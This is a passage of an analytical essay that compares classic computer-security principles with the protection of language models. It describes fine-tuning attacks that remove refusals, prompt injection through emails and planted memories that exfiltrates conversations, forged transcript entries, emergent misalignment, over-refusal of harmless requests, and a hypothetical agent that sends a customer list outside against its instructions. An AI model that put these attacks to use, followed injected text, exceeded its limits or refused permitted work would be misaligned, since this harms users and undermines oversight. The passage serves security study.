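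According to one reply to Pace's post, developers may never have to face a powerful adversary inside a model if they can detect the beginnings of one and stop it from developing. Their detector would have to be very reliable, but it would not have to outwit an opponent. This is a fair point about models that do not yet work against inspection, but training such a model can still have the effect Pace describes. If a developer retrains the model whenever an inspection finds a fault, and stops when it finds none, any remaining faults will be ones the inspection method cannot find.

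A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some methods out of training and using them only for a final check. These methods will then give more informative results, but only until someone uses them to guide training or learns how to get around them. Open design requires more, because the protection must hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works.

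## Tamperproof mechanisms and safety trained into the weights

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof, meaning that it keeps working when an attacker who understands it tries to change it. This requirement covers more than the monitor's code, because the monitor's decisions also depend on the data it consults and its input. In the base-and-bound check, the code is the circuit that compares numbers, the data are the base and the bound, and the input is the address that a program requests.

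A monitor is tamperproof against a subject if the subject cannot change the monitor's code or data, directly or by sending it an unusual request. The subject must be able to choose its request but not forge the rest of the monitor's input, such as the record of who is asking.

An operating system's kernel meets these conditions the same way the supervisor in Saltzer and Schroeder's example did, with protected memory and fixed entry points. It looks up the caller's identity in its own records. A careful kernel also copies the details of a request before checking them, so the caller cannot change them between the check and the use. The request can then contain anything. If a program asks to open a file called "ignore the access list", the kernel looks for a file with that name and reports that there is none. Bugs can break this protection, for instance by letting an overlong request overwrite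 the kernel's own data. That risk is one reason to want a proof like seL4's.

In a safety-trained model, the weights take the place of the code. They also hold most of the relevant data, because there is no separate table of forbidden requests. Any rules the developer writes for the model to read arrive as input, along with the user's request.

### Further training and the removal of refusals

Safety training works by changing a model's weights, so more training can change them again. Qi and colleagues were among the researchers who found in 2023 that a little further training could undo a model's refusals. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a few harmful examples can be enough, and even training on harmless material can weaken refusals by accident.

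In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that further training rarely changes what a model can do, an explanation that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability, and a small amount of suitable training brings the ability back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the same view of safety training.

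*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that refusal depends on one direction, a fixed pattern in the activations that can be present more or less strongly. Suppressing this pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal is therefore less thoroughly mixed into the rest of the network than one might expect, but this mainly helps an attacker. A kernel's designer isolates the protection code to shield it, whereas nothing shields this pattern from someone who can alter the weights or activations.

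People have exploited these weaknesses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of published language models are versions trained specifically to disable the safeguards.

### Training meant to survive tampering

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. Some methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for staying safe afterward. Others scramble the activations that harmful topics produce, so an attacker has less to recover.

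Inventors of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The safeguards have held up much less well when other people ran the attacks. Casper and colleagues put the best independently tested resistance at several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Many methods failed within dozens of steps.

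Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They subjected 21 models with downloadable weights, five of which had extra defenses, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but can answer few questions correctly. When they searched without the limit, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

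An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but models with 32 billion and 70 billion were about as easy to alter in a smaller trial.

The defense that lowered the worst score most, by 0.12, also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18 before anyone tampered with it. Part of this drop came from failing to follow the required answer format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

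Defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defense against this attack, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could protect a company that retrains a model and overlooks a few harmful examples in its data. But an attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps, and the same defense had almost no effect against the full attack.

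### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to share knowledge about a dangerous subject still has that knowledge. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing text about that subject from the pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on the filtered data.

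The filtered models did far worse on the biology questions and no worse on unrelated tests. They still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (text fragments) of relevant scientific text, which was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly broke the scrambling defense.

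Filtering whole documents can discard a useful text because of one short dangerous passage. It can also miss short passages that a model still learns from. The language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology.

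Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models with filtered training data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models in both studies were far smaller than the most capable ones in use. In this experiment, models that knew little medicine also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered model did, despite fears of the opposite.

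Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for download, in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They also report poor results for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training text, but not behavior that requires no special knowledge. For example, a model needs to know a good deal of virology to help with a bioweapon, but it can threaten someone without any specialized knowledge. In computer security, the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a defender, so removing it would make the model less useful to both.

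The filter also has to recognize what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. The paper describes an alternative that steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen group of weights during pretraining, so that the developer can delete that group afterward. Such methods have worked even when the filter found only half of the harmful examples. They also come closer than ordinary training to the separate components that Saltzer and Schroeder expected, though the developer isolates the dangerous knowledge rather than the safeguard.

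Filtering facts out of a model's training data does not help if the user supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding the scrambling defense prevented this, but combining further training with the abstracts defeated every defense the researchers had.

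This weakness could be an advantage for a provider that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. The knowledge would then be an object in the 1975 sense, with an access list, which is not possible while it is spread through the weights.

### Weights to download and weights behind an interface

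The experiments above assume that the attacker can write to the weights. Anyone can do so with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. In terms of the access policy, *P*(*s*, *M*, write) = allow for every person *s* who downloads a copy. Filters that the developer ships with the model do not help, since the user can switch them off. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make removing them more laborious.

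Many of the most capable models are available only through an interface. Users send and receive text, while the weights stay on the provider's computers and the provider decides who may change them. The weights of such a model can be about as well protected against outside users as a kernel's code. Outside users therefore cannot always alter safety training, so the claim that it is not tamperproof needs a different basis for hosted models.

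One exception is when a provider lets customers train their own version of the model through the interface, which lets them change the weights without direct access to them. Providers screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues cite attacks in which data crafted to pass the screening still produces a model that behaves harmfully.

A provider that controls the weights can also correct a mistake. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, it went back to an earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working. That model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

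The provider controls changes to the model's weights, but not what users type or what strangers write in the web pages and emails the model reads for them. A hosted model can therefore still be attacked through its input, even if its weights are perfectly protected.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a company sets up a model to help its staff with email. The prompt, the text that the model receives, begins with the company's rule *r*, which forbids forwarding customer records. An employee then makes a request *u* for a summary of the day's messages, and the software adds the messages *m*. One message from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the records to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model was only supposed to read.

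The software joins all three parts into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence:

*p*(next token | *r*, *u*, *m*).

The rule *r* and *m* both affect the answer as text, and how much each counts depends on the weights and on the wording of the other. Nothing applies *r* to *m* the way the supervisor applies an access list to a request.

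Developers mark where each part of the prompt begins, and they train models to give the company's instructions priority over a stranger's. The software can prevent the stranger from inserting a genuine marker, but the model's tendency to follow the markers is learned, so whether it extends to an unfamiliar message again depends on generalization. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared rules written in the prompt with Anderson's three requirements and found that the rules meet none of them. The stranger's text can weaken a rule's effect, the model can act without following the rule, and nobody can analyze the rule fully without analyzing the weights that interpret it.

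Conventional computers once had a similar problem. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) call this a root cause of software vulnerabilities. An attacker could send machine instructions where a program expected a name, then use a bug to make the processor run them.

Processor designers responded with the no-execute bit, a setting for each block of memory. When it is on, the processor may read the block's contents but will not run them. Operating systems can then make each block writable or executable, but not both. The attacker's bytes arrive in a writable block, so the processor stops with an error when told to run them. This reliably stopped processors from running newly delivered instructions, but attackers later found ways to chain together pieces of code that were already in executable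 blocks.

The no-execute bit works because reading a number and executing it are different operations in a processor, and the hardware can detect which one it is about to perform. A language model applies the same kinds of multiplication and addition to every token, whether the token comes from the company's rule or the stranger's sentence. It has no separate execution step that a no-execute bit could block.

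*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that even a perfect separation would not determine what the model should do, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds during a task. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install software expects it to read and follow the installation guide. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts that a page loads from elsewhere, but a browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script may do. An agent usually has much less reliable information about where an instruction came from.

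### Records that the attacker can write to

Prompt injection is more serious because its effects can outlast the conversation. Many assistants now keep notes about their users and read them at the start of later conversations. The model's future decisions depend partly on these notes, so they need the same protection as the supervisor's table.

In one attack on the ChatGPT Mac app, a malicious document or web page could plant instructions in the Memories feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts this as a failure of tamper resistance, because users would expect the stored memories to reflect their own preferences. The attacker needed no access to the weights, and correcting the model's answer to the original document would not have removed the planted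 instructions.

Li and colleagues found related weaknesses in three programs that let a model work on a developer's computer: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each can resume an earlier session from a saved transcript. When the researchers added a forged entry to the transcript, all three treated it as something the user had said. Multics gave each running program an identifier that the program could not forge, whereas these agents read the speaker's identity from an ordinary file. The experiments tested whether the agents had such a boundary, not how often real attackers get past it. Unlike the mixing of tokens, this fault is in conventional software, and its developers could repair it by checking that nobody has altered the file.

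### Defenses inside the model against persistent attackers

A developer can train a model on many examples of prompt injection, or ask it to look for instructions hidden in the material it reads. These defenses may stop every attack in a fixed collection, but an adaptive attacker is harder to stop because he knows which defense the developer used and revises the attack after each failure.

Defenses have a poor record against such attackers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past defenses that mark instructions and data separately, and that adaptive attacks have also beaten defenses that try to detect hidden instructions. Attackers have not needed substantially more effort to succeed. Zhang, Su and colleagues cite a test in which even advanced models failed to resist prompt injection about 85% of the time. That figure dates from no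 later than May 2025, and newer models may do better on the same test, but a better score on old attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist new ones.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that defenses inside the model will always fail against persistent attackers. This is an unproven extrapolation from repeated failures of such defenses, first in image classifiers and then in language models. A new design that kept instructions and data apart throughout the network could prove it wrong.

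Greater ability alone probably won't remove the problem. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo, which it could influence during play only through its moves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, presents this as a difficult case for optimists, since the whole purpose of a Go program is to withstand an opponent. Go is much narrower than language, and the essay accepts that greater capability often improves resistance to attack, but it gives no reason to expect that the improvement will be enough.

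### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of safety training can reply that this standard is too strict, since people fit locks even though locks don't stop every burglar. A refusal deters the casual user, and an attacker who has to retrain a model or try hundreds of wordings may give up. This reply is correct but incomplete, and it describes the kind of protection that Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor.

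A designer has to estimate a work factor before using it. This is possible for passwords because the attacker has to search a known set of possibilities. Nobody can make such an estimate for safety training, which doesn't force the attacker into a search of that kind. Researchers can only report how much effort their own attacks took, and a better attack may take less. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results.

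They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack would take perhaps tens of dollars and a few minutes of computing. Getting the training material may be harder. The data set and questions that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. That is a substantial barrier for an amateur, but a government or a well-funded group could afford it.

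Security also depends on how many attackers have to do the work themselves. A thief who wants a hundred accounts has to guess a hundred passwords. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and publish the result, and everyone after that only needs to download it, however long the first person worked. A model trained on filtered data holds up somewhat better, because someone first has to collect the missing knowledge, but that also has to be done only once.

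FAR.AI's 2023 essay also contrasts machine-learning systems with conventional software. Both contain flaws that a determined attacker can find, but years of security work had made serious flaws in major operating systems too hard for most attackers to find. Machine-learning systems were still alarmingly easy to exploit after nearly a decade of research, although attacks on image classifiers had become harder. More recent failures to defend against prompt injection fit the same pattern.

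Manufacturers of burglary-resistant safes rate some of them by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools. The owner relies on an alarm to bring someone before the time is up. Delaying an attacker helps protect a hosted model in the same way, if the company notices repeated attempts and can block the account or change the model before one succeeds. Someone who has downloaded a copy can work on it for as long as they like without the company noticing.

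## Fail-safe defaults and inputs unlike the training data

Attackers, companies that connect new tools, and users who make new kinds of requests can all give a system inputs that its designers never considered. Saltzer and Schroeder expected such gaps. They wrote that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so it is safer to deny access by default. In their view, designers should have to justify granting access, and a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse it starts from "the wrong psychological base".

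### A permission list and a new tool

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read email, search the calendar and draft replies. It can put these three actions on a permission list *L* and apply the rule

*P*(*a*) = allow if *a* ∈ *L*, and deny otherwise.

Or it can write an exclusion list *E*, containing "delete files" and "change passwords", and apply the rule

*P*(*a*) = deny if *a* ∈ *E*, and allow otherwise.

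If the agent can attempt only these five actions, the two rules always agree. A month later, an engineer connects a tool that transfers funds from the company's bank account, and forgets to update the list.

| | Permission list | Exclusion list |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent tries to transfer funds** | Denied, because the action is not on the list | Allowed, because the action is not on the list |
| **How the company finds out** | Someone in accounts complains that a payment failed | Someone notices that money is missing |

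The engineer made the same mistake in both cases, and only the rule for unlisted actions differs. Refusing an urgent payment can be expensive, but people notice the refusal quickly and can correct the mistake by adding one entry to the list.

Denying by default protects only against omissions. If the engineer adds "transfer funds" to the permission list without thinking, the agent can transfer funds. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to the mechanism's implementation as well as to the visible permission list. By the same reasoning, a check that crashes before it reaches an answer should deny access.

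### A learned rule has no "otherwise"

A trained language model has no unlisted cases for a default to handle. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so it produces an output even for text unlike any of its training examples.

A model with a single input shows what can happen. Let *x* measure how alarming a request sounds, and suppose that every training example had an *x* between 0 and 1. Training produces this probability of refusal:

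*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(2*x* − 1))).

This is the logistic function of 2*x* − 1, which turns any number into a probability. The model refuses 27% of the time at *x* = 0, 50% at *x* = 0.5 and 73% at *x* = 1. At *x* = 5 the probability is 0.9999, so the model almost always refuses. At *x* = −5 it is about 0.00002, so the model almost never refuses.

Neither value is based on evidence, because the training data contained nothing near 5 or −5. The line 2*x* − 1 continues in both directions, so the model is far more certain there than anywhere it had examples. The model's refusal at 5 may happen to be the safe answer.

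Replacing 2*x* − 1 with 2*x* − 1 + 0.4*x*(*x* − 1) gives another curve that would have fitted the examples about as well. For *x* between 0 and 1, the two refusal probabilities never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, and a developer would need well over a thousand examples to tell the curves apart. At *x* = −5, the second curve gives a refusal probability of 73%.

Larger networks can behave in the same way. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one linear region, where the gap between the network's scores usually keeps growing. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a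 sentence consists of fragments from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up in this way. Experiments are needed to find out how language models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

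Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points on every training level, so training on those points could not favor the first over the second. An agent that lost its skills along with its goal would have been less worrying because it would mostly have stood still or died.

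A success rate can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of them after the coin had moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made color the right choice over shape.

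Agents became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze, where an agent looking for cheese kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In each case the researchers already knew what would change in the test. A developer who can foresee the change can add examples of it to the training data, much as the engineer could have updated the list if she had remembered.

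### Emergent misalignment

The CoinRun agents were small networks trained only on the game, but language models trained on a large part of what people have written can also generalize in ways their developers did not want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly, and calls for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

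Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they generated questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, a model that was asked for quick ways to make money proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that received only a score for each answer from a grader that rewarded mistakes.

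Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature they interpreted as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment.

Later results vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six smaller models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Changing how fast the model learns seems to help less than changing the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several schedules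 for raising and lowering the learning rate. None produced a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the most systematic comparison, training eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on questions outside the subject of the training. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before training and *r*′ the rate afterward, their measure is

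Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half the largest possible increase. Averaged over behaviors and data sets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training the same models on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect.

The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method left important parts of most of its layers untouched, so the training may have had little effect on it. Gemma-4-31B's Δ averaged only 0.079 but was 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

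Tests that use only the usual questions can miss a change in a model's behavior. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on eight questions that researchers have used since the original experiment, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is partly predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to draw answers that were more harmful. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Putting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice written as program code, roughly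 halved the misalignment.

This helps explain the effect, but it is of limited use for judging a single request. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. When they paraphrased the prompts or added random text to them, distance alone did not predict how the harmfulness would change. A more elaborate measure did better, but they had to fit it to the answers of models that had already become misaligned.

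### Refusing harmless requests

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on both kinds of prompt. When one user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory. Some false refusals might be acceptable if they came with protection against harmful requests, as they do with a permission list.

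They often do not. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.03, in effect zero. These four models show the range on one set of prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

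Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts but still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. The unsafe-answer rates are less certain than the refusal rates because they varied considerably depending on which model did the grading.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers biology, where both kinds of mistake can be serious. It has 47 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, for a protein from a dangerous germ, and for a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Another 15 prompts asked openly for help causing harm, and three of the models refused only one of 75 attempts at these.

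Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated the cases by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its refusal rate on the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Even the most dangerous group described legitimate research, so the score measures only whether a model reacts to the danger of the target. Anthropic's models refused often, but nearly all their refusals followed a few fixed patterns. The researchers attribute these refusals mainly to filters in the service around the models, not to the weights.

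As Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, people notice false refusals. A researcher whose automated pipeline stops halfway will complain, and according to Weidener and colleagues, companies now compete to advertise fewer such failures. Someone who gets the harmful answer they wanted has no reason to report it. Developers therefore hear much more about false refusals than about harmful answers, which may push them toward permissiveness.

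A false refusal is also harder to correct in a model than in a list. The company can add "transfer funds" to its list without changing the answer for any other action, whereas retraining a model can change many answers at once. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that asked the model to take on a persona and found that false refusals fell substantially in later Llama models but rose in the Gemma 2 series. On a different set of prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas found that the false refusal rate rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B.

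### Teaching a model to abstain

Developers can try to give a model a fail-safe default by training it to say that it doesn't know, or to pass the decision to a person. This helps on requests like those in the training examples. But abstaining is also a learned output, so whether the model abstains on an unfamiliar request still depends on how well its training generalizes.

Suppose the one-number model has three options, "answer", "refuse" and "ask a person". Each option's score is a straight line in *x* with a different slope, and the model outputs the option with the highest score. That is the option with the greatest slope at large positive values of *x*, and the one with the smallest slope at large negative values. "Ask a person" can therefore be the output at one extreme but not at both, however many examples the developer supplies between 0 and 1.

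*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a different formula for the extra option that solves this. In ReLU classifiers, the extra class provably dominates the original classes as an input moves far from the training data. A trained system can therefore have a real default, one that follows from its design and not from the examples. But the guarantee covers only inputs that are numerically far from the training data, and a dangerous request may be numerically close to harmless ones.

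### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another repair leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is. The system refuses any input whose score exceeds a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one common method, which treats an input as familiar if the model is confident about it.

The logistic model's confidence never exceeds 73% on the range it learned from, but at *x* = −5 it is 99.998% confident that it should answer. A detector that relies on this confidence would pass that request more readily than any request from the training range. Hein and colleagues reduced this problem for image classifiers by training them to have low confidence far from the data, including at the nearby points with the highest confidence they could find. The error on ordinary images stayed about the same.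 A detector can also measure distance from the training data directly. In the example, it would only have to check whether *x* lies between 0 and 1.

No single number measures how unlike the training data a text is. A request for a poison recipe in Zulu is unfamiliar in its language but not in its subject, and a poem about a new kind of telescope may be unfamiliar but harmless. Li and colleagues' results suggest that distances between activations are informative, though less so when a prompt is reworded. People also use assistants largely for things they have not asked before. If a detector wrongly stops 1% of a million harmless requests a day, 10,000 requests are refused, and the developer will be tempted to raise the threshold.

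### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is attractive because it gives a mathematical guarantee without assumptions about how the model works. The developer collects *n* calibration examples that the model did not train on, each with its correct decision. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct decision, so a high score means a bad mistake. To be right 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold *q*. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new request, the system keeps every decision whose score would be at most *q*. If exactly one decision remains, the system follows it; otherwise, it asks a person.

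The method guarantees that the correct decision will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. The proof uses only symmetry. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it does not exceed *q*.

The method works as promised on the logistic model for requests between 0 and 1. If requests are spread evenly over that range and the correct decisions match the model's probabilities, *q* is about 0.66. The system then keeps any decision with a probability of at least 0.34. It asks a person whenever *x* is between about 0.17 and 0.83, which is sensible because both decisions are fairly likely there. But at *x* = −5 the model gives "answer" a probability of 0.99998, so the system keeps only "answer" and goes ahead without asking anyone.

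The proof is valid, but the request at −5 did not come from the same source as the calibration examples, so the guarantee does not cover it. Statisticians have versions of the method for changing conditions, but these require either knowing how the new inputs differ from the old ones or learning the correct decisions soon afterward and adjusting. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all requests. If 1% of requests concern weapons, the system can be wrong about every one of them and still be right about 90% of all requests.

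### Good averages and safe defaults

Optimists can reply that these examples underrate large pretrained models. The CoinRun agent had not learned what a coin was, but a language model has already learned a great deal about what people consider harmful, and safety training only has to connect refusal to it. A few thousand examples can then teach the model to refuse harmful requests that nobody listed. Emergent misalignment supports this view, since training on bad advice about cars led to other kinds of bad conduct rather than random behavior. If harmful behavior generalizes to related kinds of harm, good behavior should generalize similarly, and the 200 harmless examples that repaired the insecure-code model suggest that it does. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, which shows that reducing one error need not increase the other.

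This is good evidence that training often works, and a developer choosing between two models should care about it. But an average depends mostly on common requests, while a default matters in the cases that nobody considered. Suppose 999 requests in 1,000 resemble the training data, and the model gets one in 10,000 of those wrong. On the remaining unfamiliar requests it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is

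0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006.

The model is right 99.94% of the time, but on unfamiliar requests it is right only about half the time. A test on ordinary requests would barely detect the problem.

The company's agent may have handled email perfectly for a month before the engineer connected the funds-transfer tool, but none of that work involved moving money. It might still refuse a suspicious transfer because it has read a great deal about fraud. The permission list blocks the first transfer regardless of the agent's record. Developers can write such a list because the agent has a limited number of tools. Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so for the content of a model's answers, developers still have to rely largely on how well its training generalizes.

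## The model as a possible adversary

Suppose the company's email agent sends a customer list to an outside address one night. The log shows the message and where it went, and at least three explanations fit:

- An attacker steered the model. A stranger's email contained an instruction to forward the list, and the agent followed it.
- The model made an error. An employee asked it to send the list to Dana, and it picked the wrong Dana from the address book.
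- The model pursued an aim that its developers did not intend. Training had rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the agent sent the list to an outside service that could complete its report, although its instructions forbade this.

Here, a model has an "aim" if its actions keep leading toward the same result and it takes another route when something blocks the first. The term doesn't imply feelings or wishes. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had an aim in this sense, because it got around enemies and obstacles to reach the end of the level.

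The right repair depends on the explanation, and so does the value of testing the repair:

| Explanation | What stops the behavior | If the model detects that it is in a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Blocking the attacker's message | Usually no difference, since testers can send the same message |
| **Error** | Correcting the model's information, or training it on similar cases | Usually no difference |
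| **Unintended aim** | Changing the aim, or closing every route to it | The behavior may vanish until the test is over |

OpenAI drew part of this distinction in 2026 when it described its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. It treated misuse by malicious people and unauthorized action by the model as separate dangers, each needing its own protection.

### Malicious users, borrowed programs and trap doors

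"Computer Security Technology Planning Study" (1972) and "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) already distinguished error from malice. Anderson complained in the 1972 study that commercial designers had considered only a benign environment, in which any apparent violation was presumably an accident. Those designers' controls could contain accidents, but a hostile user who could write programs would get past them.

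A reference monitor works the same way whichever explanation is right. The base-and-bound check blocks a read at address 62,000 whether the program has a bug or a hostile author. The three cases therefore call for the same treatment for any access that a separate mechanism controls. The differences between them matter where safety depends on the model's own behavior, and where someone has to judge that behavior from tests.

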